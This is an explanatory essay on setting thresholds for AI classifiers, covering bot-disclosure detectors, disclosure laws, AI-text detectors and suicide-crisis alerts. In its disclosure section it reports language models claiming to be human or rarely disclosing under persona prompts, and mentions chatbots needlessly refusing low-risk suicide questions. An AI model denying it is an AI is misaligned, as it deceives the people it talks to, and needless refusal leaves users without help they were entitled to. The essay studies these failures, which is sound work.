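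A company can aim for a cap stricter than the available data can support, but it can't show that it has met the cap. A small firm whose bot gets five sincere questions a day would need 599 days to collect 2,995 of them, and it would probably have changed the detector by then. Kaur shows that a test without failures reveals little about rare failures. A run of 520 trials without a failure is only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

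### Moral choices inside the labels

All these figures depend on which turns the labellers count as sincere questions. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 questions are doubtful, and eight of B's ten misses are among them. If the labellers decide these are not sincere, B has two misses in 900 questions, and its miss rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. B would then meet a 0.5% cap without any change in what callers heard.

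Douglas gives an example from toxicology in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. In 1978, researchers at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in rats exposed to dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Pathologists read the same slides again in 1980 and 1990, and the tumour counts changed. The seven experts in 1990 could not readily agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless raises few false alarms but may miss some cancers, which makes the chemical look safer than it is. According to Douglas, the 1990 reading led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxins.

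Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, because the slides from the two higher doses also showed liver damage and so were recognisable. Most of the doubtful growths were on those slides. A phone company can limit the problem by publishing its miss rate both with and without the doubtful questions. Where reliable answers exist, Bakalar and colleagues also suggest comparing labellers' decisions with those answers to estimate how much evidence each labeller demands, and whether they demand more for some groups than for others.

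### Groups and changes over time

An average miss rate can hide a group that bears most of the misses. The miss rates given earlier were 10.5% for callers with a strong regional accent and 0.5% for everyone else. If both groups ask equally often, callers with the accent bear about 5.3 of the ten deceptions a day, although they make up only one caller in twenty.

A random sample of 299 sincere questions would include only about 15 from callers with the accent. Finding 299 from those callers would mean labelling about 600,000 turns, so hiring people with that accent to make test calls is more practical. Testing several groups takes more questions from each, because every extra test is another chance for a bad detector to pass by luck. To be 95% confident in ten clean results taken together, the company would need 528 questions from each group.

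As Long's caving example showed, unequal error rates don't by themselves mean that one group's interests get less weight. He also discusses a real case, COMPAS, software that American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. In one Florida county, 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who were not rearrested. Yet a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. The error rates differed because the overall rearrest rates did, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

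The company should therefore also compare the two groups' implied exchange rates. If one in 60 turns right at the threshold contains a sincere question for most callers, but one in ten does for callers with the accent, the rates are 59 and 9 awkward disclosures per deception. The company is then giving the second group's deceptions much less weight. If the rates are equal, the detector has weaker evidence about callers with the accent. The company still has a strong reason to improve it, because these callers run 21 times the risk of being deceived, and Dworkin's fairness principle requires roughly equal exposure.

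Measurements also go out of date. Suppose a news story about voice bots makes callers ask twice as often, so that 2% of turns contain a sincere question. If the error rates stay the same, the bot misses 20 questions a day instead of ten, and 40% of its alarms are correct instead of 25%. The miss rate is still 1%, so a company that caps it need not change anything. But a score that used to indicate a 1% probability of a sincere question now indicates about 2%, so a company that uses a cost ratio must recalibrate its scores.

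New speech-recognition software could raise the miss rate. The company can't detect this from the number of alarms, because a fall could mean either fewer questions or more misses, so it has to keep labelling unflagged turns. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a way to repair safety classifiers in 100 cases of such drift. The method repaired 79 with at most 1,200 new labels per case, and 87 with as many labels as the data could supply.

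### A written threshold record

The company should write down its reasons when it chooses a threshold. Otherwise, later staff and auditors will see the threshold but not know whether anyone argued for it. The entries below use invented details.

| Field | Entry for the phone bot |
|---|---|
| Kind of each error, and why | A miss is a norm violation, because a caller who sincerely asked and got no honest answer would still have a complaint after a refund. A false alarm is a nuisance, because an unneeded "I am an AI" wrongs nobody. |
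| Decision rule | Cap misses, then choose the available setting with the fewest false alarms. No lottery between settings. |
| Cap and its source | 2%, overall and in every group tested. Most of a panel of 200 callers accepted what this allows: a 21% chance of at least one deception in ten years of monthly calls. |
| Setting chosen | B |
| Marginal exchange rate implied | Moving from A to B added 62 awkward disclosures per deception prevented. Moving to C would add 1,870. |
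| Evidence and uncertainty | 100,000 turns drawn at random over a month. Ten misses in 1,000 sincere questions, so the miss rate is below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. Callers with a strong accent: five misses in 50 questions, so the cap is not met. Doubtful questions counted as sincere. |
| Who was consulted | The panel, including 40 callers with a strong accent; the labellers; the company's lawyers |
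| Who decided | The head of product, by name and date. One engineer's written objection is attached. |
| What would reopen the choice | An upper limit above 2%; a new speech recogniser; sincere questions above 2% of turns; a change in the law; the cap adding more than 1,000 disclosures per deception prevented; a new setting that prevents further deceptions for fewer than 100 each |
| Action now due | Retrain the detector on accented speech within eight weeks. Until then, also disclose whenever the speech recogniser is unsure of the caller's words, and count the extra false alarms. |

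With only the average, the company would have recorded that B met its cap and taken no action.

### Who is entitled to decide

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether measuring errors can be separated from deciding how bad they are, as engineers may claim when they say they only do the measuring. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that it can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner warned that scientists who make these decisions haphazardly leave part of their method "out of control".

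Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, recounts Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply that scientists should report probabilities and let other people act on them. A doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio needs to be surer that the vaccine contains no active virus than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey, so no scientist can accept or reject the hypothesis on behalf of both. Rudner had already answered a similar objection by saying that to report a probability is to accept a hypothesis about what the probability is. Rudner is right that engineers must judge when their measurements are good enough, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide how bad a deception is.

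Douglas has a stronger answer to Jeffrey. Scientists make many value judgments during the research, as with the doubtful slides, and the people who set policy never see them. If scientists ignore the consequences of those judgments, nobody considers them.

Karaca finds the same problem in machine learning. Engineers often weight misses and false alarms differently while training a detector, and different weightings can produce different detectors from the same data. A manager who later adjusts the threshold may not know about the earlier choice. But Karaca also argues that once the test cases and labels are fixed, measuring how well a detector's outputs match them requires no social value judgment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers what people conclude from such measurements, using a contest to predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that the outcomes are hard to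 predict could make social policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could lead governments to expect too much of algorithms.

Karaca says engineers should weight each kind of error by how much risk a model's intended users can bear. In his example of a credit model, the user is the bank, not the applicant it may wrongly turn down. This is a poor guide for the phone bot, whose user is the company, because we can't infer what callers would accept from the company's willingness to deceive them.

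Engineers may choose the sampling method and sample size, provided they disclose how they handled doubtful cases. The callers bear both errors, so they have the best claim to set the cap, and the company can then choose a setting within it. When one group bears the misses and another the false alarms, neither can fairly decide for both, and a legislature or regulator has a better claim. Wei and colleagues describe a democratic principle in EU law that anyone subject to an interference with their rights must be able to influence its origin through elections. They want platforms to report both the share of removals that are correct and the share of violations caught, so that regulators can see how a threshold balances the two errors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI developer a score of 0% for seeking outside views on acceptable risk, having found no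 evidence that it had asked the public or regulators.

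## Disclosure: telling people that they are talking to a machine

The phone bot's error rates are invented, but researchers have built and measured real detectors for the question it has to recognise. They have also tested whether modern language models disclose that they are machines. In both cases, a miss is more serious than a false alarm. The reverse is true when software labels a person's own work as machine-made, because a false alarm then amounts to an accusation.

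### The R-U-A-Robot study

Gros and colleagues published 6,800 labelled utterances in 2021. Of these, 2,720 ask whether the listener is a machine, 3,400 do not, and 680 are ambiguous because "I am a chatbot" might or might not be a suitable reply. The researchers produced the questions with a grammar, a set of rules that combines phrases into many versions of one question, and expanded it with suggestions from 34 people. They chose many of the other utterances to be confusing, such as "Do you know about robotics?"

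The labels required judgment. "Are you a nice person?" counts as a question about identity, but "Are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous, since the user may already know they are talking to a machine. "Do you have feelings?" is neither an identity question nor an ambiguous one, because "I am a chatbot" would not fully answer it.

Gros and colleagues compared five detectors. The most advanced was BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of text. They also used the grammar as a detector, which flagged any question it could have produced. It therefore scored perfectly on questions it had generated, so the researchers collected 370 new utterances from another 31 people, including 143 questions about identity. Recall is the share of those questions that a detector catches, or one minus the miss rate.

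| Detector | Weighted precision | Recall | Questions missed, of 143 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 84.7% | 80.4% | 28 |
| Most similar known example | 78.5% | 80.4% | 28 |
| FastText (short word sequences) | 87.9% | 64.3% | 51 |
| BERT | 96.4% | 93.7% | 9 |
| Grammar | 100% | 47.6% | 75 |

The grammar raised no false alarms but missed more than half the questions. A company that chose a detector by precision alone would therefore pick the one that leaves the most people deceived. BERT's miss rate of 6.3% is slightly higher than the phone bot's at A. Real callers may be easier to understand than the survey's participants, because the survey encouraged them to be creative.

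Precision is normally another name for the true-alarm share. Gros and colleagues changed the formula to give a detector some credit for disclosing when an utterance is ambiguous:

weighted precision = (correct alarms + 0.25 × alarms on ambiguous utterances) / all alarms.

Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms, 80 on clear questions and 20 on ambiguous ones. With a credit of 0.25 for each ambiguous case, it scores 85%. With no credit for those cases it would score 80%, and with full credit 100%. Giving 0.25 credit treats a disclosure to someone who may not have been asking as three quarters of a false alarm, which is a moral weight that no measurement could have supplied. Neither the formula nor recall penalizes staying silent on an ambiguous utterance. A designer who thinks that people who may be asking deserve an answer would need different measures, and might then prefer a different detector.

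The study also had 96 people rate replies to a question like "Are you a robot?" on a scale from 1 to 7. For appropriateness, "I am human" averaged 2.9 and "I am a chatbot" 6.3. "Sorry, I don't know" averaged 2.6, no better than the lie, so these ratings do not distinguish deceiving someone from failing to answer.

Every "I am a chatbot" in the study followed a real question about identity, so nobody rated a needless disclosure, such as one given in reply to a question about robot vacuum cleaners. The ratings therefore show that people want an honest answer when they ask, but not how much they mind a disclosure when they haven't asked. A company can't use these ratings alone to decide how many needless disclosures to accept to avoid one missed disclosure.

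### Language models with a human persona

In January 2021, Gros and colleagues typed 100 versions of the question "Are you a robot?" into existing systems. Amazon Alexa confirmed that it was not human 15 times and mostly failed to understand the question. Google Assistant confirmed it 35 times. Blender, a research chatbot trained on human conversations, confirmed it 8 times and claimed to be human 70 times. Today's language models usually understand the question, but whether they answer honestly depends heavily on the instructions a company gives them.

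Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, tested six models in text. They asked each model in 20 different ways whether it was an AI, under 35 different system prompts (the instructions a company writes before a conversation starts), and repeated every combination ten times. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", most models disclosed almost every time. When it described a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most models disclosed less than 50% of the time. When it included an instruction not to admit to being AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to a prompt with that instruction still left the rate below 25%.

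*RealityTest* (2026), a larger test from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine in situations such as a chat with a bank's customer service. They gave 3,152 questions in five languages, and the researchers put the direct ones to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank agent or a companion. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% among the text models and from 10% to 57% among the speech models. GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time, GPT-5.1 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 92%. Newer models may differ, but even the best model tested had a higher miss rate than the phone bot at A.

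The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in the text results, and the choice of model for 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%, which is another reason not to test a bot only on questions its own engineers wrote.

The rate also depends on what graders count as disclosure. *RealityTest* counts only an unambiguous statement of being an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) also accepts denials of human experience, such as "I don't have personal experiences", even if the model otherwise stays in character. Someone who hears that from a supposed financial adviser may still be unsure whether it is a machine, so the stricter count better measures whether people learn the truth.

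These failures are also harder to excuse than the phone bot's. Its detector misses some questions by accident, whereas a manager who writes "never say you are AI" causes the misses deliberately. Under such an instruction, three of the best text models and three of the best speech models in *RealityTest* disclosed only 3–27% of the time. A manager who just gives the bot a human name and personality may not want to deceive anyone, but these results make the deceptions foreseeable, and a careful company would test for them.

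One remedy is a separate detector that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and makes the system tell them that they are, whatever persona the model has. Gausen and colleagues suggest such filters, but warn that attackers can sometimes trick or remove them. A company that adds a detector again has to choose a threshold for triggering it.

### How rules define the question

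Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* asked directly about identity. Another 18% asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), and 11% requested something that would be hard for a machine ("Can we video call?"). About 37% contained no explicit test, because some participants misunderstood the task and others preferred to check in other ways or leave the conversation. A law that requires disclosure has to specify which of these people are entitled to it.

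Utah's law originally required a business to disclose that a consumer was dealing with generative AI if the consumer asked or prompted it. Since *S.B. 226* took effect on 7 May 2025, the question must be "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out. The law firm Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* describes this change as narrowing the duty. The Utah Legislature kept the wording when it amended the chapter in 2026.

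This high threshold spares businesses from guessing what a remark like "You sound odd" means, but someone who tries to find out tactfully may have no right to an answer. People asked directly more often in customer-service situations than in others, so the 31% probably understates how many consumers the Utah rule protects. *RealityTest* suggests that people on dating sites ask less directly because the question could offend a real match. A business can still disclose more readily than Utah requires.

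California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires disclosure even if the user doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires an operator to give a notice if a reasonable person "would be misled" into believing that it is. But the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) paraphrases the test as whether a reasonable person "could be misled", which would require a notice on much weaker evidence.

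An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers raised the threshold while considering the bill. They limited the notices to cases where users would be misled, and dropped the reminders every three hours for users the operator does not know to be minors. The people still missed are mainly those who are easier to mislead than a reasonable person. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the phone bot. An earlier California law, from 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

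Article 50 of the EU's AI Act starts from the opposite default. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people have had to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed other deadlines in the Act, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it did not change this one. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the only grace period, until 2 December, was for older systems that had to start adding machine-readable marks to the content they generate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

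In its July guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) sets a low threshold for disclosure. It treats a system's nature as "obvious" only if an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt" about it. A company can't rely on the exception for obvious cases if the public can use the system and vulnerable people, such as children, would find its nature less obvious. The company must also disclose whenever someone asks about the system's nature or seems likely to be confused about it.

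The table applies the two rules that depend on what a user says. The legal entries are plausible readings, not rulings.

| What the user says | Utah | EU guidelines | R-U-A-Robot label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" | Disclose | Disclose | Question about identity |
| "Please tell me you are a person" | Doubtful | Disclose | Question about identity |
| "If you are human, tell me your shoe size" | Probably no duty | Disclose | Ambiguous |
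| "Do you have feelings?" | No duty | Probably disclose | Not a question about identity |
| Nothing, but plainly believes the bot is human | No duty | Disclose | None |

A detector trained on the R-U-A-Robot labels would therefore miss some cases that the EU guidelines cover, even if it reproduced every label. The company would have to relabel the examples as well as lower the threshold.

Developers who write rules for their own models face the same choice. Gausen and colleagues suggest a principle that an assistant must honestly disclose that it is an AI "whenever asked about its identity". They would apply it to "Are you a human?" but not to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as being about a role. Their principle makes no exception for a user who wrote the scene and is asking in character. A rule limited to sincere questions would spare that user an interruption, but the model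 would have to judge sincerity, and it would misjudge and deceive some people who had stopped playing. Since an interruption is a small loss and the user can resume the game, the model should disclose when in doubt.

### Notices that need no trigger

A notice at the start of every conversation removes the need to detect when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. It also reaches people who never ask because they don't suspect it. Gausen and colleagues accept that disclosure on request cannot help those people.

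Suppose the phone bot begins each of its 10,000 daily calls with "This is an AI assistant", and the number of sincere questions falls from 1,000 to 200. At B, with the same error rates, the bot would then miss two questions a day instead of ten. That is 1,250 announcements for each deception prevented, whereas moving from B to C would add 1,870 awkward disclosures for each one. An announcement at the start of a call is also less awkward than one in the middle. The calculation leaves out callers who would have mistaken the bot for a person without ever asking.

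People stop noticing disclosures when they see too many of them. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and advises companies to keep notices proportionate. It expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, with reminders where users are vulnerable, may become attached to the system or are seeking advice on matters such as health or money. For phone calls, it recommends a spoken statement at the start and considers a distinctive tone insufficient by itself.

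Habituation causes another kind of miss, in which a caller hears the notice without taking it in and is as mistaken as one who never heard it. To find these misses, the company has to ask a sample of callers after the call what they thought they were talking to, because it cannot find them by reviewing its detector's scores.

Notices also depend on the business that deploys the system. Gausen and colleagues point out that a fraudster can leave them out, and that in January 2026 Claude and Character.AI showed theirs in small print. An opening notice therefore works best with a low threshold for answering later questions. People who ask after the notice probably didn't take it in, so they deserve an honest answer even when their wording is vague.

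### When the false alarm is an accusation

In May 2024, Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" to images on its platforms, relying on markers that editing software leaves in image files. According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, the label soon appeared on pictures that AI had not created. The website PetaPixel found that changing a "tiny speck" with an AI tool in Photoshop was enough to trigger the label. The Jerusalem Post reports that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, was among those who complained.

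Most of these photographers lost little time or money, but the label implied to their audience that they had passed off a machine's work as a photograph. They would still have had a complaint if Meta had compensated them. Meta's software had often detected the marker correctly, but Meta mistakenly treated evidence that someone had used an AI tool as evidence that AI had made the picture.

Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users can click for more detail, rather than requiring stronger evidence before applying it. The new label covers content that people made or edited with AI tools, according to Meta's own account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. This replaces a false accusation with a true but vague statement. However, a photograph with one retouched speck now has the same label as a wholly invented scene,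 so the label protects viewers less from deception.

Missing labels can also mislead viewers who take them as a sign that a picture is real. Suppose that 20 of every 100 images are synthetic and that 14 of those are labelled, with no false alarms. Six of the 86 unlabelled images are then synthetic, or 7%, so viewers have some reason to trust unlabelled images more. If only two are labelled, the figure is 18%, close to the 20% for all images, and viewers have almost no reason to trust unlabelled images more.

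An accusation of using AI can do much more damage to a student. Detectors of AI-written text now make few false alarms on wholly human writing, at least on their strictest settings. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two commercial detectors on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. Applicants from 2020 to 2022 wrote their essays before they could have used ChatGPT, so any flag on those essays is almost certainly false. On strict settings, GPTZero flagged 0.1–0.3% of them and Pangram flagged 0.1% or fewer. The researchers found no sign that international applicants faced more false alarms than others.

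Because a university judges applicants rather than single essays, a detector has five chances to wrongly flag someone who submits five essays. On the strict settings, detectors falsely flagged at least one essay for between 0.2% and 1.4% of applicants, depending on the year and the detector. Including essays that a detector labelled a mixture of human and AI writing raised the range to about 3–12%.

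How likely a flag is to be right depends on how many people used AI. In 2025, GPTZero's strict setting flagged 56% of applicants, and with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, only about 1% of those flags would be wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants used AI and the detector caught them all, the same false-alarm rate would add about 13 innocent applicants, about a fifth of all flags. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, it would flag 114 innocent applicants, more than twice the number who used AI. An innocent applicant's risk of being flagged equals the false-alarm rate, however common cheating is.

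Other tests are consistent with low error rates but too small to confirm them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false alarms from the same two detectors on 200 human-written texts. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Light editing with AI is a much bigger problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published research. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013–15. Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero 9%, though some of these may have been written with AI. The researchers then had a language model improve the prose of each abstract, and the detectors flagged 38–80% of the edited versions, depending on the detector and period. They caught fewer than 4% of machine-written versions that another program had disguised. The edits went beyond correcting grammar,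 and results for published abstracts may not hold for student essays. Still, if a university lets students polish their own work with AI, its detector may flag students who follow the rules and miss those who pay to have machine-written work disguised.

Raising the threshold would hardly help. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram still flagged 14.9% of recent abstracts, down from 15.8%, and about 80% of the edited ones.

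Doing without a detector does not prevent false accusations either. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen essays. In an experiment, five of its staff rated up to 100 essays on how likely each was to be AI-written. GPTZero had classed half of the sample as human-written, and those essays received about a third of the ratings that leaned towards AI. Staff also gave lower scores to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In real admissions, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of a place. An applicant whom a reader wrongly suspects may lose marks without learning of the suspicion or having a chance to answer it.

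A miss can do harm here, because an honest applicant may lose a place to someone who cheated. But the cheat is responsible for that deception, while the university itself makes a false accusation. If the university regards the accusation as the worse error, it should, like a criminal court, punish only on strong evidence. A flag alone can still justify a milder response. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work, which gives an innocent student a way to clear their name before anyone decides against them.

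## Crisis detection: when to alert relatives or police

A chatbot company that sees signs of suicidal thoughts can show the user a helpline number, alert someone close to them or call the police. The phone bot's false alarms were a nuisance at every threshold, but false alarms in crisis detection can become violations as the response grows more intrusive.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Some of them tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 at 29, had confided in ChatGPT for months, but her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT had recommended a helpline, but it is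 unclear whether she contacted it.

### Helpline messages

A detector that shows a helpline number only has to recognise what the user is expressing now. *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) tested 29 chatbots with a series of messages expressing increasingly severe suicidal thoughts. None met the original criteria for an adequate response. About half met a looser standard, and the rest were inadequate. One common failure was not giving emergency contact details, so a chatbot could recognise the danger and still do badly.

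In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any of the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the levels in the middle. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly, which makes dangerous answers rarer but needless refusals more common.

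OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in its own tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, the remaining 9% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Companies have since replaced the models in all three tests, so the results are better evidence of where detectors struggle than of how often they fail today.

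Even a good detector would show the helpline number to many people who don't need it. If it missed 10% of the 1.35 million users who express suicidal intent each week and raised a false alarm for 1% of everyone else, it would show the number to about 1.2 million of those users and 9 million others. About 12% of its alarms would be correct.

False alarms may be acceptable if a needless message does little damage. One fear is that mentioning suicide could put the idea into someone's head. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. A researcher's question is different from an automatic message, but the result makes this harm seem less likely.

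A crisis-line message does more damage when it replaces the answer. A student who asks for national suicide statistics and gets only a phone number still lacks the statistics, and someone who wants to talk about a bad week may feel brushed off and stop talking. A chatbot can avoid much of this by answering the harmless part of what the user wrote and adding the number below. A false alarm is then only a nuisance, so the company can set a low threshold.

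California's companion chatbot law of 2025 requires operators to have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, a count that will include false alarms but not users whose suicidal thoughts went undetected.

### Predicting a death

Whether a user will attempt suicide is much harder to detect than what the user is saying, but some people want alerts to relatives or the police to depend on it. Belsher and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 17 studies with 64 models and more than 14 million participants. Most models scored well on overall accuracy, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as at risk of suicide went on to die by it.

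Later models have not removed the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies. About 6% of the people whom the algorithms classed as high-risk later died by suicide. Despite these false alarms, the algorithms classed as low-risk more than half of those who later died by suicide or returned to hospital after harming themselves.

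The table shows why, using three imaginary detectors. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 1.35 million users, or 1,350 people, would die by suicide within a month without help, and that each detector misses 20% of them. All the figures except the 1.35 million are invented.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | Needless alerts | True-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,080 | about 67,400 | 1.6% |
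| 1% | 1,080 | about 13,500 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,080 | about 1,350 | 44% |

The first detector correctly classifies 95% of the people who would survive and 80% of those who would not, yet it sends 62 needless alerts for every correct one. The third detector's false-alarm rate is fifty times lower, but most of its alerts are still needless.

This calculation counts an alert as false whenever the user would have survived. Few people would apply that definition to a friend, who might survive acute danger by luck and still need company that evening. Suppose we change only the definition of a real case, so that it covers anyone in acute danger now. If 10% of the 1.35 million users are in such danger, a detector with the same error rates as in the first row (20% misses and 5% false alarms) would be right in 64% of its alerts.

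Aiming at present danger also lets a reviewer check an alert by reading the conversation, which can't show whether the person will later die. It also prevents an alert that saves a life from being recorded as a false alarm because nobody died.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts for parents whose ChatGPT accounts are linked to their teenagers'. If software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. The company acknowledges that it may raise an alarm when there is no danger, but thinks it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

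That judgment about the exchange rate implies that a miss is worse than a false alarm, so OpenAI should send an alert at some probabilities below one half. It leaves open how far below. Thresholds of 40% and 1% both fit the statement, and a family would experience them very differently.

A needless alert tells parents about a teenager's private thoughts, or about thoughts the teenager never had. Whether this wrongs the teenager depends partly on consent. The teenager has to accept the invitation to link accounts, but only parents can opt out of the alerts. If the teenager unlinks the account, OpenAI notifies the parent. This is weaker consent than an adult gives to an arrangement they can end without anyone being notified.

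Parents, unlike strangers or employers, have a claim to know when their child is in danger. So most needless alerts to caring parents probably wrong the teenager only slightly, if at all, provided the message reveals only what is necessary. OpenAI says it will share only what parents or emergency services need. The wrong is much greater when the teenager was writing about violence at home and the alert goes to the person responsible. Those cases may be rare, but a higher threshold would not solve the problem, because stronger evidence of distress does not make the recipient any safer. Reviewers would also have to check who will receive the alert before sending it.

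Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026, parents have also received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. A false alarm of this kind wrongly accuses the teenager, like a mistaken claim that a student cheated. The teenager should get a chance to answer the accusation. That chance matters less when the message only asks a parent to check on them.

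### Alerts to a chosen contact

OpenAI built stronger protections into the version for adults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user names one adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and usually aim to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message without details or transcripts.

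Each protection changes a false alarm differently, and consent changes it the most. A user who agreed to these alerts has no grounds for complaint merely because the reviewers were mistaken. They would have grounds if OpenAI sent the transcript or skipped the review, because they did not agree to either. The contact has also consented to the worry that a false alarm may cause.

The advance notice protects users from a secret report. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that, under this feature, no conversation goes to human review unless the user gets the notice first. This partly answers the earlier objection to reviewers reading thousands of private conversations that turn out to be harmless. The notice may also cause missed crises, since a user who learns that a friend may be told could stop writing or deny that anything is wrong.

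Human review reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't change what kind of error they are. Like any second check, it also adds misses. The limited message makes a false alarm less damaging, and OpenAI's sample text includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation. But a contact who knows only that suicide "came up" cannot tell whether to call tomorrow or drive over tonight.

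OpenAI also changes the moral kind of a miss by offering the feature. An enrolled user has made a plan for their worst moments and may rely on it. If OpenAI neglects the monitoring, it fails someone to whom it made a commitment. If it monitors carefully and still misses a crisis, it has less clearly wronged the user, because it tells users that no system is perfect and that the feature is no substitute for emergency services.

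The larger gap is among people who never enrol. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee writes that ChatGPT had never told her, her editor or several other users about Trusted Contact. A colleague who opened a new account was not told about it either. When she asked the voice version about the feature, it replied that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only when pressed. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

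Suppose that 5% of users in acute danger have enrolled and the system catches 90% of them. The system then alerts someone for 4.5% of all users in acute danger. Lowering the threshold until the system catches 95% raises this to 4.75% but adds false alarms. Doubling enrolment instead raises it to 9%. OpenAI could therefore protect far more people by offering the feature when users open an account than by adjusting the detector.

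The experts NPR interviewed broadly supported that order. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought it ideal to offer the feature before any emergency. In focus groups held by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, warned that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others. A prompt that arrives only in a crisis may therefore reach people when they are least willing to accept it.

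### The account flagged before Tumbler Ridge

The best-known failure to warn concerned violence against other people, which neither kind of alert would have covered. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a letter from OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) to Canada's AI minister, staff closed the account and considered referring it to the police, but decided against a referral because they had not found "credible and imminent planning".

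On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother, her 11-year-old half-brother, five students and a teacher before killing herself. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban.

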